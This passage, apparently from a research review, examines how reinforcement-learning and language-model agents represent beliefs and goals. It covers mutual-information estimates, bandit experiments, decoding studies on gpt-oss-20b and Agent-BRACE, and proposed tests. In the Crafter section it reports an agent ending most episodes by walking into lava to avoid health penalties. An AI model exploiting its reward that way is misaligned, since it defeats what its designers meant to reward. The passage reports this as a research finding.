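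They measured the *mutual information* between hidden states and beliefs, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Their estimator trains a separate network, T, to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. A real pair is a hidden state h and the correct belief b at the same moment, while a shuffled pair combines a hidden state with a belief from another moment. The estimate is the highest value that training can find for

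average of T(h, b) over real pairs − ln(average of e^T(h, b) over shuffled pairs)

Suppose there are two equally likely beliefs and the hidden state always identifies the right one. If T gives 0 to matching pairs and a very large negative number to mismatched pairs, the first average is 0. Half of the shuffled pairs match by chance, so the second average is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.69 nats, or one bit, the correct value. If T instead gives −1 to mismatched pairs, the estimate is only 0.55 bits. A poorly trained T therefore underestimates the information, and the method gives a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

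The T-maze has 102 possible states before the agent makes its final turn, so a perfect record of the state contains 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. Information and reward rose together during training, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

Lambrechts and colleagues then added one or four irrelevant variables to each task. Each variable drifts at random and the agent gets a noisy reading of it at every step, exactly as with the first boat when its engine is off. As training went on, the hidden states generally contained more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. In the T-maze, however, one type of recurrent network did not lose information about the irrelevant variables, and it also failed to learn the task when there were four of them.

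With four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, the hidden states still contained more information about those variables than about the maze. This doesn't mean that the networks prioritized them, because there are at most 6.67 bits to record about the maze and far more about four drifting variables. Recording only which of four equally likely ranges each variable was in would already take 8 bits. The change in information during training is therefore better evidence of what the reward encourages than the total amount.

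The agent's actions can't affect how the irrelevant variables drift or how accurately it measures them, but they do affect how long an episode lasts. A trained agent finishes the maze sooner, and shorter episodes leave less to remember. A drifting variable is typically about 12 units from its starting point after 150 steps, the limit in this maze, compared with 7 after 51 steps. The data route could therefore account for some of the fall in information, but probably not all of it, because the information kept falling long after the networks had found the optimal policy.

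The rest of the fall must come from the training signal or from limited capacity. Training on reward does nothing to preserve a network's memory of an irrelevant variable, even if the network has spare capacity. Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the experiment with larger hidden states.

In a further test without irrelevant variables, Lambrechts and colleagues measured the information while the agents took random actions. It still rose over training, though it was lower when more actions were random. The networks had therefore learned to track relevant facts in situations their own policies would rarely produce. But this test changed only the data used for measurement, and the training data still came mostly from the networks' own choices.

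### Networks that learn not to learn

The data route is easiest to see when a network decides whether to gather data at all. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) uses two slot machines, one of which always pays 0. The other pays a noisy amount whose mean is drawn for each episode from a Gaussian centred on −1, so it is usually the worse machine but sometimes the better one. The number of pulls in an episode is the agent's *lifetime*.

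Suppose the agent tests the second machine n times and then chooses one machine for the rest of its lifetime T. Its expected total reward is

−n + (T − n) × g(n)

The first term is the expected loss from the tests, and g(n) is the expected reward per pull afterwards, including the times when the tests lead the agent to return to the safe machine and earn 0. The table gives the total when the means and the noise in each payout both have a standard deviation of 1.

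| Test pulls | Lifetime of 20 | Lifetime of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.52 | 1.49 |
| 2 | −1.22 | 2.27 |
| 3 | −2.09 | 2.17 |

An agent with 100 pulls should test the second machine twice. An agent with 20 pulls should never test it, even though it is the better machine in about one episode in six. Testing becomes worthwhile when the lifetime reaches 41 pulls. If the noise had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, testing would not be worthwhile even with 100 pulls, because the agent would need too many pulls to learn anything useful.

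Lange and Sprekeler trained networks over a range of lifetimes, spreads and noise levels, and the amount of testing followed the pattern of the optimal solution. Near the boundary between testing and not testing, the outcome also depended on the random starting weights. They trained 1,000 networks that differed only in these weights on one problem where testing was slightly better. Some learned to test the second machine and others never tried it. Networks trained on the same objective can therefore track different things.

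The hidden states of a network that tested the second machine settled into one of two regions, depending on which machine was better, while those of a network that never tested it settled into a single region.

The second network never pulled the second machine, so it received the same payouts of 0 whether that machine was good or bad. A perfect Bayesian with the same record would also have had the same belief in both cases, so the single region doesn't show that the network was unable to learn. To test whether the network could have used the information, a researcher would have to feed it a record that included pulls of the second machine.

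The same pattern appeared in a grid world with rewards of three sizes. The smallest was always in the same place, while the larger ones moved between episodes. Agents trained with short lifetimes kept walking to the small reward, and those trained with longer lifetimes searched for the larger ones. Agents generally did worse when tested with a different lifetime from the one they were trained with.

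### Keeping the data fixed

In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first trained networks to predict sequences of symbols until the predictions were as good as Bayes' rule allows. Each sequence's hidden source had two parts, a task variable and a nuisance variable. The researchers then trained the networks to make a decision whose reward depended only on the task variable. By design, the decisions had no effect on the sequences, so any change in how a network treated the nuisance variable had to come from the further training and not from a change in the data.

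Three measurements of the nuisance variable often disagreed: how well a decoder could recover it, how much it affected the decision, and how much of the variation in the network's activations it accounted for. In one case, when the networks learned from demonstrations that ignored the variable, a decoder could still recover the part of it that helps predict the next symbol, 98 percent as well as before, but the variable's effect on the decision fell to 15 percent of its original size.

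Other networks reached the same reward by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from their original behaviour, but the nuisance variable still affected their decisions as much as it had at the start. The reward a network earns therefore doesn't determine whether an irrelevant variable affects its decisions.

Li and colleagues had to add strong *weight decay*, a constant pull of all the weights towards zero, for 50,000 training steps to erase information almost completely. Even then, the training erased only information that neither the objective nor the prediction of the next symbol required. Decoders could recover at most 1.2 percent of it. "The reward's indifference alone erases nothing," they conclude. Weight decay acts somewhat like limited capacity, because it penalizes every connection the network keeps.

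This fits the T-maze results better than it may seem to. Without weight decay, information useful for neither reward nor the next prediction also declined in Li and colleagues' networks, but it didn't disappear. Their networks also started with the whole belief, whereas a network that learns from reward from the beginning might never acquire the irrelevant part.

Most of these experiments used *transformers*, the architecture behind language models. A transformer can look back over a whole sequence. Li and colleagues also tested recurrent networks, which have to carry everything forward in the hidden state. After training on demonstrations, a recurrent network almost stopped using part of the nuisance variable when updating its state, although a decoder could still recover about half of that part.

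A network trained on reward sometimes has to track variables that don't affect the reward, because it needs them to update its belief. For example, if a machine's warning light may be wired backwards, the owner can't tell whether a lit bulb means a fault without knowing the wiring, even though the wiring doesn't change the value of a repair. When Li and colleagues linked the two variables in a similar way, the recurrent network kept using the nuisance variable under every objective.

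### A world model seen through its value

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, by Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), studies an agent in a richer environment, Crafter, which is a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earned a reward the first time it completed each of 22 achievements. The paper examines the agent's *critic*, the network that estimates future reward from the current observation.

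They edited one feature of a situation at a time and checked whether the critic's estimates changed in line with the game's rules. In one test, they took 3,483 situations in which the agent was about to mine its first diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe, and compared each with versions missing the diamond, the pickaxe or both. In 95.6 percent of them, the critic gave the highest value to the version with both. A critic that ranked the four versions at random would do so 25 percent of the time. In similar tests, the critic usually valued water most when the agent was thirsty and in poor health.

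These tests can't show whether the critic has a goal-neutral model, because its output combines what it has learned about the world with how much a situation is worth to the agent. For instance, mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, yet the critic typically gives a lower value to a situation with stone and the pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to tools in the inventory indicating that the agent has already collected many of its rewards. A critic that represented the rule for mining stone perfectly could still rank the two situations this way.

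The agent has no memory, so the study doesn't compare a hidden state with a correct belief. It also examines a single training run with one set of rewards, and the recovery theorem for general agents guarantees little about an agent with such narrow goals.

One result shows how a small change in the objective can alter the data an agent collects. The agent ended 69 percent of its episodes by walking into lava, often when its food, water or energy was low, which avoided the penalties for losing health. Naderi and colleagues trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for dying. This agent stopped walking into lava and became better at the two hardest achievements, so it probably gained more experience of the later game. Comparing the two critics on the same edited situations would show whether that experience also improved the model.

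### Separate beliefs about separate things

If a network stores its beliefs about different parts of the world separately, researchers could read or change one belief without disturbing the others. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, looked for this separation in transformers trained to predict the messages of simulated agents. The transformers had no reward and took no actions, so the study is a comparison case where none of the three routes can carry a preference for one agent over another.

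When the observer sees every message and the agents' starting states are independent, the correct belief about the whole group splits exactly into one belief per agent. In one experiment with five agents, a joint belief would need 59,048 numbers, while separate beliefs need 40. The transformers' activations used close to the number of dimensions needed for separate beliefs.

In a test with two agents, decoders recovered the correct belief about each agent almost perfectly. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the transformer's belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence. The transformer's predictions moved about 98 percent of the way to the correct predictions for the new belief, so it was using the information the decoders had found. The replacement did not work for every process they tried.

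Hiding one agent's messages can break the separation. An odd reply from the other agent might then mean that it is in an unusual state or received an unusual message. Each explanation becomes less likely as the other becomes more likely, so the observer has to track combinations. In one set of experiments, hiding messages raised the number of dimensions in the correct belief from 8 to about 22, and the transformers' activations also spread over more dimensions.

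This suggests that when a network chooses what to observe, the data route could affect how its beliefs are organised as well as how accurate they are. If its objective gave it no reason to look at one of the two agents, its beliefs about them might end up tangled together. This can't be tested with Ehrlich and colleagues' transformers, which had no choice about what they saw.

### An experiment to separate the three routes

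The boat with the unknown engine could provide a more complete test. Suppose researchers train two recurrent networks to steer it, one with a low penalty on effort and one with a high penalty, and they decode a better estimate of the engine's strength from the low-penalty network. They could start by giving both networks the same record of pushes and positions. If the decoded estimates then matched, the earlier difference would have come from the data each network collected while steering.

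If the estimates still differed, any of the three routes could be the cause. The network trained with the high penalty would rarely have experienced strong pushes, so it might handle them badly for lack of practice. To rule this out, the researchers would have to train new networks under each penalty on the same set of voyages. If the estimates differed even then, the cause would have to be the training signal or limited capacity. If the difference shrank as the networks grew larger, limited capacity would be the more likely cause.

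Q-learning suits this experiment because it can learn from actions that another policy chose. Lange and Sprekeler's training method is less suitable because it learns from the network's own actions, so changing the objective also changes the training data.

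## Reading beliefs and goals out of language-model agents

A language-model agent receives a goal and observations as text, usually writes out some reasoning, and then replies with an action. Most of these agents' tasks are too open-ended for anyone to calculate the correct belief. To find out why an agent failed, researchers therefore try to read its beliefs and goals from its activations and behaviour, and they usually treat beliefs and goals as separate. For example, if an agent takes a wrong turn in a maze, it may have been mistaken about where it was, or it may have known where it was but been heading for the wrong place.

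### Splitting a mistake into two parts

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal cell on a 9-by-9 grid of text characters. At each of 3,194 steps, the prompt showed the whole grid with coordinates and stated whether the model had the key. The model then reasoned and chose one of four moves.

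The researchers estimated the agent's belief by training decoders to recover its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together, the decoders gave a probability for each of the 142 possible states. The researchers estimated the agent's goal with an inverse method that gives each state a value, chosen so that the agent's moves tend to lead to neighbouring states with higher values. They made both estimates before and after the reasoning.

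The regret of a move is the value lost by not making the best move for the agent's true state. Its average over the decoded belief is the sum of two parts:

- the *belief-action gap*, which is how much worse the chosen move is than the best single move under that belief;
- the *value of perfect information*, which is how much more the agent could expect if it learned its state before moving.

Suppose the decoded belief gives a probability of 0.7 to cell A and 0.3 to cell B. Going up is worth 1 from A and 0 from B, and going right is worth 0 from A and 1 from B. On average, going up is worth 0.7 and going right is worth 0.3. An agent that knew its cell could always get 1. An agent that goes right has an expected regret of 0.7, which is the sum of a belief-action gap of 0.4 and a value of information of 0.3. An agent that goes up has an expected regret of 0.3, all of it due to uncertainty about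 its cell.

| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the agent's moves matched the decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become vaguer. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without sharpening the estimate of the state. They fitted separate value models before and after reasoning, so the unit of value may differ between the two. But the gap's share of the regret doesn't depend on the unit, and it fell from 69 to 46 percent.

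### Whose uncertainty is it?

Nothing in this grid is hidden. The prompt contains everything the decoders try to recover, so an agent that read it correctly would have no uncertainty, and the value of perfect information would be 0. Because no move can change what the agent is able to know, there is no dual effect, and the goal can't influence the belief by influencing the data. This makes it easier to treat beliefs and goals as separate, so success in the grid is little evidence that the separation would hold in a world with hidden facts.

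A good deal of the measured uncertainty seems to come from errors in the decoders rather than from the model misreading the grid. Okcu and colleagues left about a fifth of the states out of the decoders' training. For the 762 steps in those states, the belief decoded before reasoning had an average entropy of 2.79, and perfect information was worth 0.38 on average. For the other 2,432 steps, the averages work out at about 1.09 and 0.16. The choice of states to leave out affected only the decoders, so it can't have made the language model less certain.

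In a smaller test with 15 states, they asked the model whether each neighbouring cell was blocked, and it answered correctly every time. Estimates decoded from its activations were correct between 73 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the cell's direction.

The value model isn't independent of the beliefs either. It describes each state by the language model's average activations there, and the decoders use the same activations. Each average contains 8,640 numbers and there are only 142 states, so a weighted sum of the numbers could give the states almost any set of values. The activations may serve mainly to tell the states apart, while the values come from the agent's choices. On held-out states, the value model predicted 29 percent of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45 percent after, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

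In a separate experiment with a four-room grid, the same method predicted 96 percent of moves when Okcu and colleagues fitted it to an optimal planner's moves, and 45 percent when they fitted it to the agent's own. They interpret their comparisons with the planner to mean that the activations contain a cleaner ordering of the states than the agent's behaviour shows. A simpler possible explanation is that the activations record only the agent's location, which could give the same result because an optimal planner's moves depend only on the state.

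### Reasoning replaces the map with the next move

An earlier study of the same model helps to explain why the decoded beliefs became vaguer. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded a map of the grid from the activations, cell by cell. The map's accuracy fell from 75 percent before reasoning to 60 percent after, while the accuracy of a decoder for the agent's next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 percent. Longer plans were slightly easier to decode before reasoning than after, but even before reasoning the decoder recovered only 7.3 percent of five-move sequences.

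Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from spatial cues towards choosing the next action. A belief decoded at a single moment therefore depends on how close the agent is to acting. The model hasn't necessarily lost the spatial information, because the grid is still in the prompt and the model can attend to it.

They also used the decoded maps to explain mistakes. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were suboptimal in the real grid were optimal in the decoded one, so they attribute many failures to an inaccurate picture of the world rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of these matches probably arose by chance, because two of the four moves are often optimal in an open grid. A decoding error could also make a move look optimal when it was suboptimal in the agent's own picture of the grid.

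Okcu and colleagues also tested whether the information they could decode influenced the action. They could predict how decided the model was from certain activations. Pushing those activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, the same as pushing them in a random direction. Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect. When they replaced part of the reasoning with text from a different decision, the model gave the move from that decision an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move only 0.13 to 0.17. The action therefore depends heavily on the text that the agent has already written.

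Arghal and colleagues chose a fully visible grid to exclude memory, belief updating and the trade-off between exploring and acting. They also chose it because, in grids with hidden cells, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.1-Thinking (a frontier model at the time) retraced their steps unnecessarily and walked towards known dead ends.

### A belief module that receives the goal

In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) worked with text games in which much of the world is hidden. Their agent consists of two language models. A belief module writes a list of claims about the world, each with one of seven certainty labels, from "confirmed" to "unknown". A policy module reads this list, the goal and the latest observation, then chooses an action. The policy module doesn't see the full history, so the list has to contain whatever it needs from the past.

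The goal shapes the module's beliefs even though the prompt keeps the module separate from planning by forbidding it to write plans or intentions. The module receives the goal as an input, and its prompt requires it to cover every object relevant to the goal and "progress toward each sub-goal". A quarter of its reward depends on whether the agent completes the task. The rest depends on incorporating new observations, being accurate and using the full range of labels. Badly formatted lists receive no reward.

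Suppose two such agents walk through the same kitchen, one looking for a brass key and the other cooking a meal. The first might record which cupboards are locked, and the second where the knife is. Their records would differ even if every claim in them was correct.

All three routes described for recurrent networks also exist here. The policy's actions determine the observations, the success reward trains the belief module, and the module can write at most 1,024 tokens. The stated goal is a fourth route, because the same trained module can produce different beliefs from the same observations when given a different goal.

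Singh and colleagues trained the agent on one kind of game and tested it on that kind and two others. The table gives average success rates, in percent, for agents built on two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Best competing method | 59.5 | 74.0 |
| Belief module rewarded only for task success | 71.3 | 60.8 |
| Belief module frozen while the policy trains | 51.3 | 56.7 |
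| Belief module replaced by a summary of the past | 39.4 | 45.3 |

Freezing the belief module lowers the success rate by more than 20 points, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the two modules should train together. This doesn't establish that good beliefs have to depend on the goal, because the frozen module also missed the training that raised the correctness score of the full agent's claims from about 0.2 to 0.65. Removing only the success reward from the belief module's training would separate the two explanations, but none of their ablations does this.

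The third row shows how well task success alone can train a belief module. The smaller agent did almost as well when no part of its reward measured whether its beliefs were true, while the larger one lost 18.5 points. In a separate test, removing only the two rewards for tracking observations and being correct lowered the larger agent's average by just 4 points and raised its success at cooking games from 69 to 82 percent. A policy can evidently make good use of beliefs without a direct reward for their accuracy, at least in some games.

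The certainty labels are also hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues convert them to probabilities and report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). The score falls from 0.40 to 0.28 during an episode. The final score is still worse than the 0.25 a module would get by giving every claim a probability of 0.5, although the paper describes it as below this chance level.

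Part of the reason is that the conversion turns "unknown" into a probability of about 0. More than half the claims with this label were true, so it probably meant that the module had no evidence, not that the claim was false. A claim that is true 54 percent of the time adds 0.54 to the score on average if its stated probability is 0, but only 0.25 if it is 0.5. At least 95 percent of the "confirmed" claims were true.

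*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that an agent's memory depends on its task. In this work, programs learn to replace a long record of text with a few variables. For a household task of finding and placing an object, the program kept the agent's location, the places it had searched, the target's location and what the agent was carrying. Programs for other household tasks kept an object's temperature or whether it was clean. For one science task, the program kept a small model of objects and their locations, which is closer to a general picture of the world.

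### What a decoder inherits from the agent

A decoder learns from situations that the agent's own choices produced. Okcu and colleagues could use a step to fit their value model only if the recorded runs included every state that the four possible moves could lead to. If the agent consistently avoided a cell, steps from the neighbouring cells could not be used, so the method would have the least data on the places the agent most disliked. The problem would be worse with hidden facts. Suppose an agent searches only the left of two drawers. If a decoder then failed to recover a belief about the right drawer, the agent might not have one, or the decoder might have had too few examples to learn from.

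A feature that seems to represent uncertainty may instead track the value of resolving it. The two need not rise and fall together, as the game with the copper and silver coins shows, but they are hard to separate in Okcu and colleagues' data. Okcu and colleagues report averages for three sets of steps, before and after reasoning, and across these six averages a higher entropy always goes with a higher value of information. A feature that rose and fell with one would probably also follow the other.

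A step taken to gather information can also look like a goal. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found 122 attention heads, components that copy information between positions in the text, whose outputs identify the next sub-task in a programming job. Three tokens before the model began a sub-task, they could use these outputs to describe it correctly about 90 percent of the time. If a similar method described an agent's next step as "opening the cupboard", the description could be accurate without showing whether the agent wanted something in the cupboard or wanted to know what was there.

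Arghal and colleagues put a key in a grid that had no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The agent can't have been looking for information, because it could already see the whole grid. In a partly hidden grid, where the key might open a door that the agent hadn't found yet, the same detour would be much harder to interpret.

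### A shared model from pretraining

A good reply in defense of a neutral world model is that language models learn to predict a vast range of text before anyone gives them a task, which rewards knowledge about almost everything. Two agents built on the same model could therefore share most of their picture of the world, with their goals changing it only slightly. This resembles the argument that broadly competent agents need a broad model, except that here the breadth comes from predicting text.

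*From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that language models develop much richer representations of the world than their training objective requires. Its clearest example is a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A decoder can recover the full board position from the network's activations with more than 99 percent accuracy. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger language models with different architectures converged on very similar internal representations of the board. It also notes that decoders found a board, though a weaker and more jumbled one, even in random transformations of the moves, so some of the structure may come from the decoding method.

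Later training on rewards seems to leave most of the model intact. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), reinforcement learning added few new features and largely preserved the original ones, while supervised fine-tuning replaced many more. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) recovered around 80 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning by adjusting selected features in the original model. One reason may be that developers usually penalise the model for departing from its original behaviour. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), training under this penalty amounts to redistributing probability among outputs the model could already produce.

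This makes it reasonable to expect a shared, largely goal-neutral store of general knowledge, such as how locks work and where people tend to keep keys. The reply is much weaker for facts about the agent's current situation. An agent can't learn from pretraining which drawer holds the key in a particular house, so it has to look, and agents with different goals will look in different places. The two boats with the unknown engine also started with identical beliefs. In Othello, by contrast, the list of moves completely determines the board, and the network doesn't choose what to observe.

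A preserved feature may also stop influencing what the agent does, as happened in some of the networks that Li, Zheng and colleagues trained further.

### Three tests

Experiments could measure how much a language-model agent's beliefs depend on its goal. They need tasks that involve hidden facts but that agents can still do reasonably well, like the text games Singh and colleagues used.

Suppose an agent is in a house with two drawers. One contains a key, and a notice in the hall shows which one. The agent's goal is either to open a safe, which requires the key, or to feed the cat, which doesn't. Opening the wrong drawer sets off an alarm and ends the game.

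**Researchers can replay the same observations under two goals.** They write a transcript in which a housemate, who is right 80 percent of the time, says the key is in the left drawer. They give the model this transcript under each goal and decode its belief. If the drawers were equally likely beforehand, the correct probability for the left drawer is 0.8 under both goals. Because the observations are the same, any difference between the decoded probabilities must come from the stated goal, which affected either the belief or how well the decoder can read it. Training the decoder on equal numbers of examples from both goals would make the second explanation less likely.

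The goal has to come before the observations in the prompt, because in these models the activations at each word depend only on that word and earlier ones. If the goal came last, the activations for the observations would be the same under both goals, and the test would seem to confirm neutrality whatever the model did.

A related experiment shows why researchers should decode a specific belief instead of comparing whole sets of activations. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained a small transformer to find routes through a random network of 100 points, then measured how similar the final activations were for pairs of routes (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Routes about to reach the same point had a similarity of 0.29 if they shared a goal and 0.09 if they didn't.

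The goal clearly affected the activations, but it may not have affected the network's belief about its position. The final activations have to produce the next move, which depends on the goal. In a larger transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes, a decoder could still read the current position from the final activations with 93 percent accuracy.

Changing the stated goal should be an effective intervention, because language models seem to reread it as they work. Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the task description that 250 attention heads could read with the description of another task, and the model carried out the other task's next step about 94 percent of the time. But a goal built into the model by training would be the same in both replays. Testing for such a goal would require models trained on different rewards, as in the proposed experiment with recurrent networks.

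The transcript may also look strange under one of the goals, since an agent told to feed the cat would have a record of asking about keys. Researchers could measure how much this matters by collecting transcripts from agents with each goal and replaying every transcript under both goals. Asking the model where the key is would be easier than decoding its belief, but answering would then become its task. Similarly, Okcu and colleagues exclude the model's reports from their belief-action gap because a separate question may bring out information that the model didn't use in its decision.

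**One test changes what an action reveals without changing its reward.** In one version of the house, the notice names the drawer, and in another it gives the weather forecast. The instructions state in advance which kind of notice it is, and the walk to it is the same. An agent that visits the notice only when it names the drawer is probably going there for information. Comparing the versions, and also changing the goal, can show what an apparent uncertainty feature tracks. The table describes the agent before it reads the notice, with each drawer equally likely and opening the safe worth 1.

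| Goal and notice | Uncertainty about the drawer (nats) | Expected information about the drawer (nats) | Value of reading the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the safe, notice names the drawer | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Open the safe, notice gives the weather | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Feed the cat, notice names the drawer | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

A feature that represents uncertainty should be equally strong in all three rows. A feature that is weaker only in the second row tracks what the agent expects to learn, and one that is weaker in both the second and third tracks what the information is worth.

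This test is hard to do cleanly because language models respond to small changes in wording, so researchers would have to repeat it with many phrasings. A model may also have learned that reading notices usually helps in text games. It would then visit the weather notice too, out of habit, just as gpt-oss-20b went for a useless key.

**Researchers can give the agent the information at the start.** They tell it which drawer contains the key, much as an experimenter could tell the robot in the light-dark room its position. If the agent read the notice only for that information, it should now go straight to the drawer. If it still visits the notice, the reason is ambiguous, as it would be for the robot. Mentioning a drawer may also make a language model more likely to go to it. To check for this, a control prompt could mention the same drawer without saying where the key is, for example by giving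 the drawer's colour.

Even a clear result from this test wouldn't identify the agent's final goal. An agent that wanted to open the safe and one that wanted to hide the key from everyone else would both stop visiting the notice once they knew which drawer to open.
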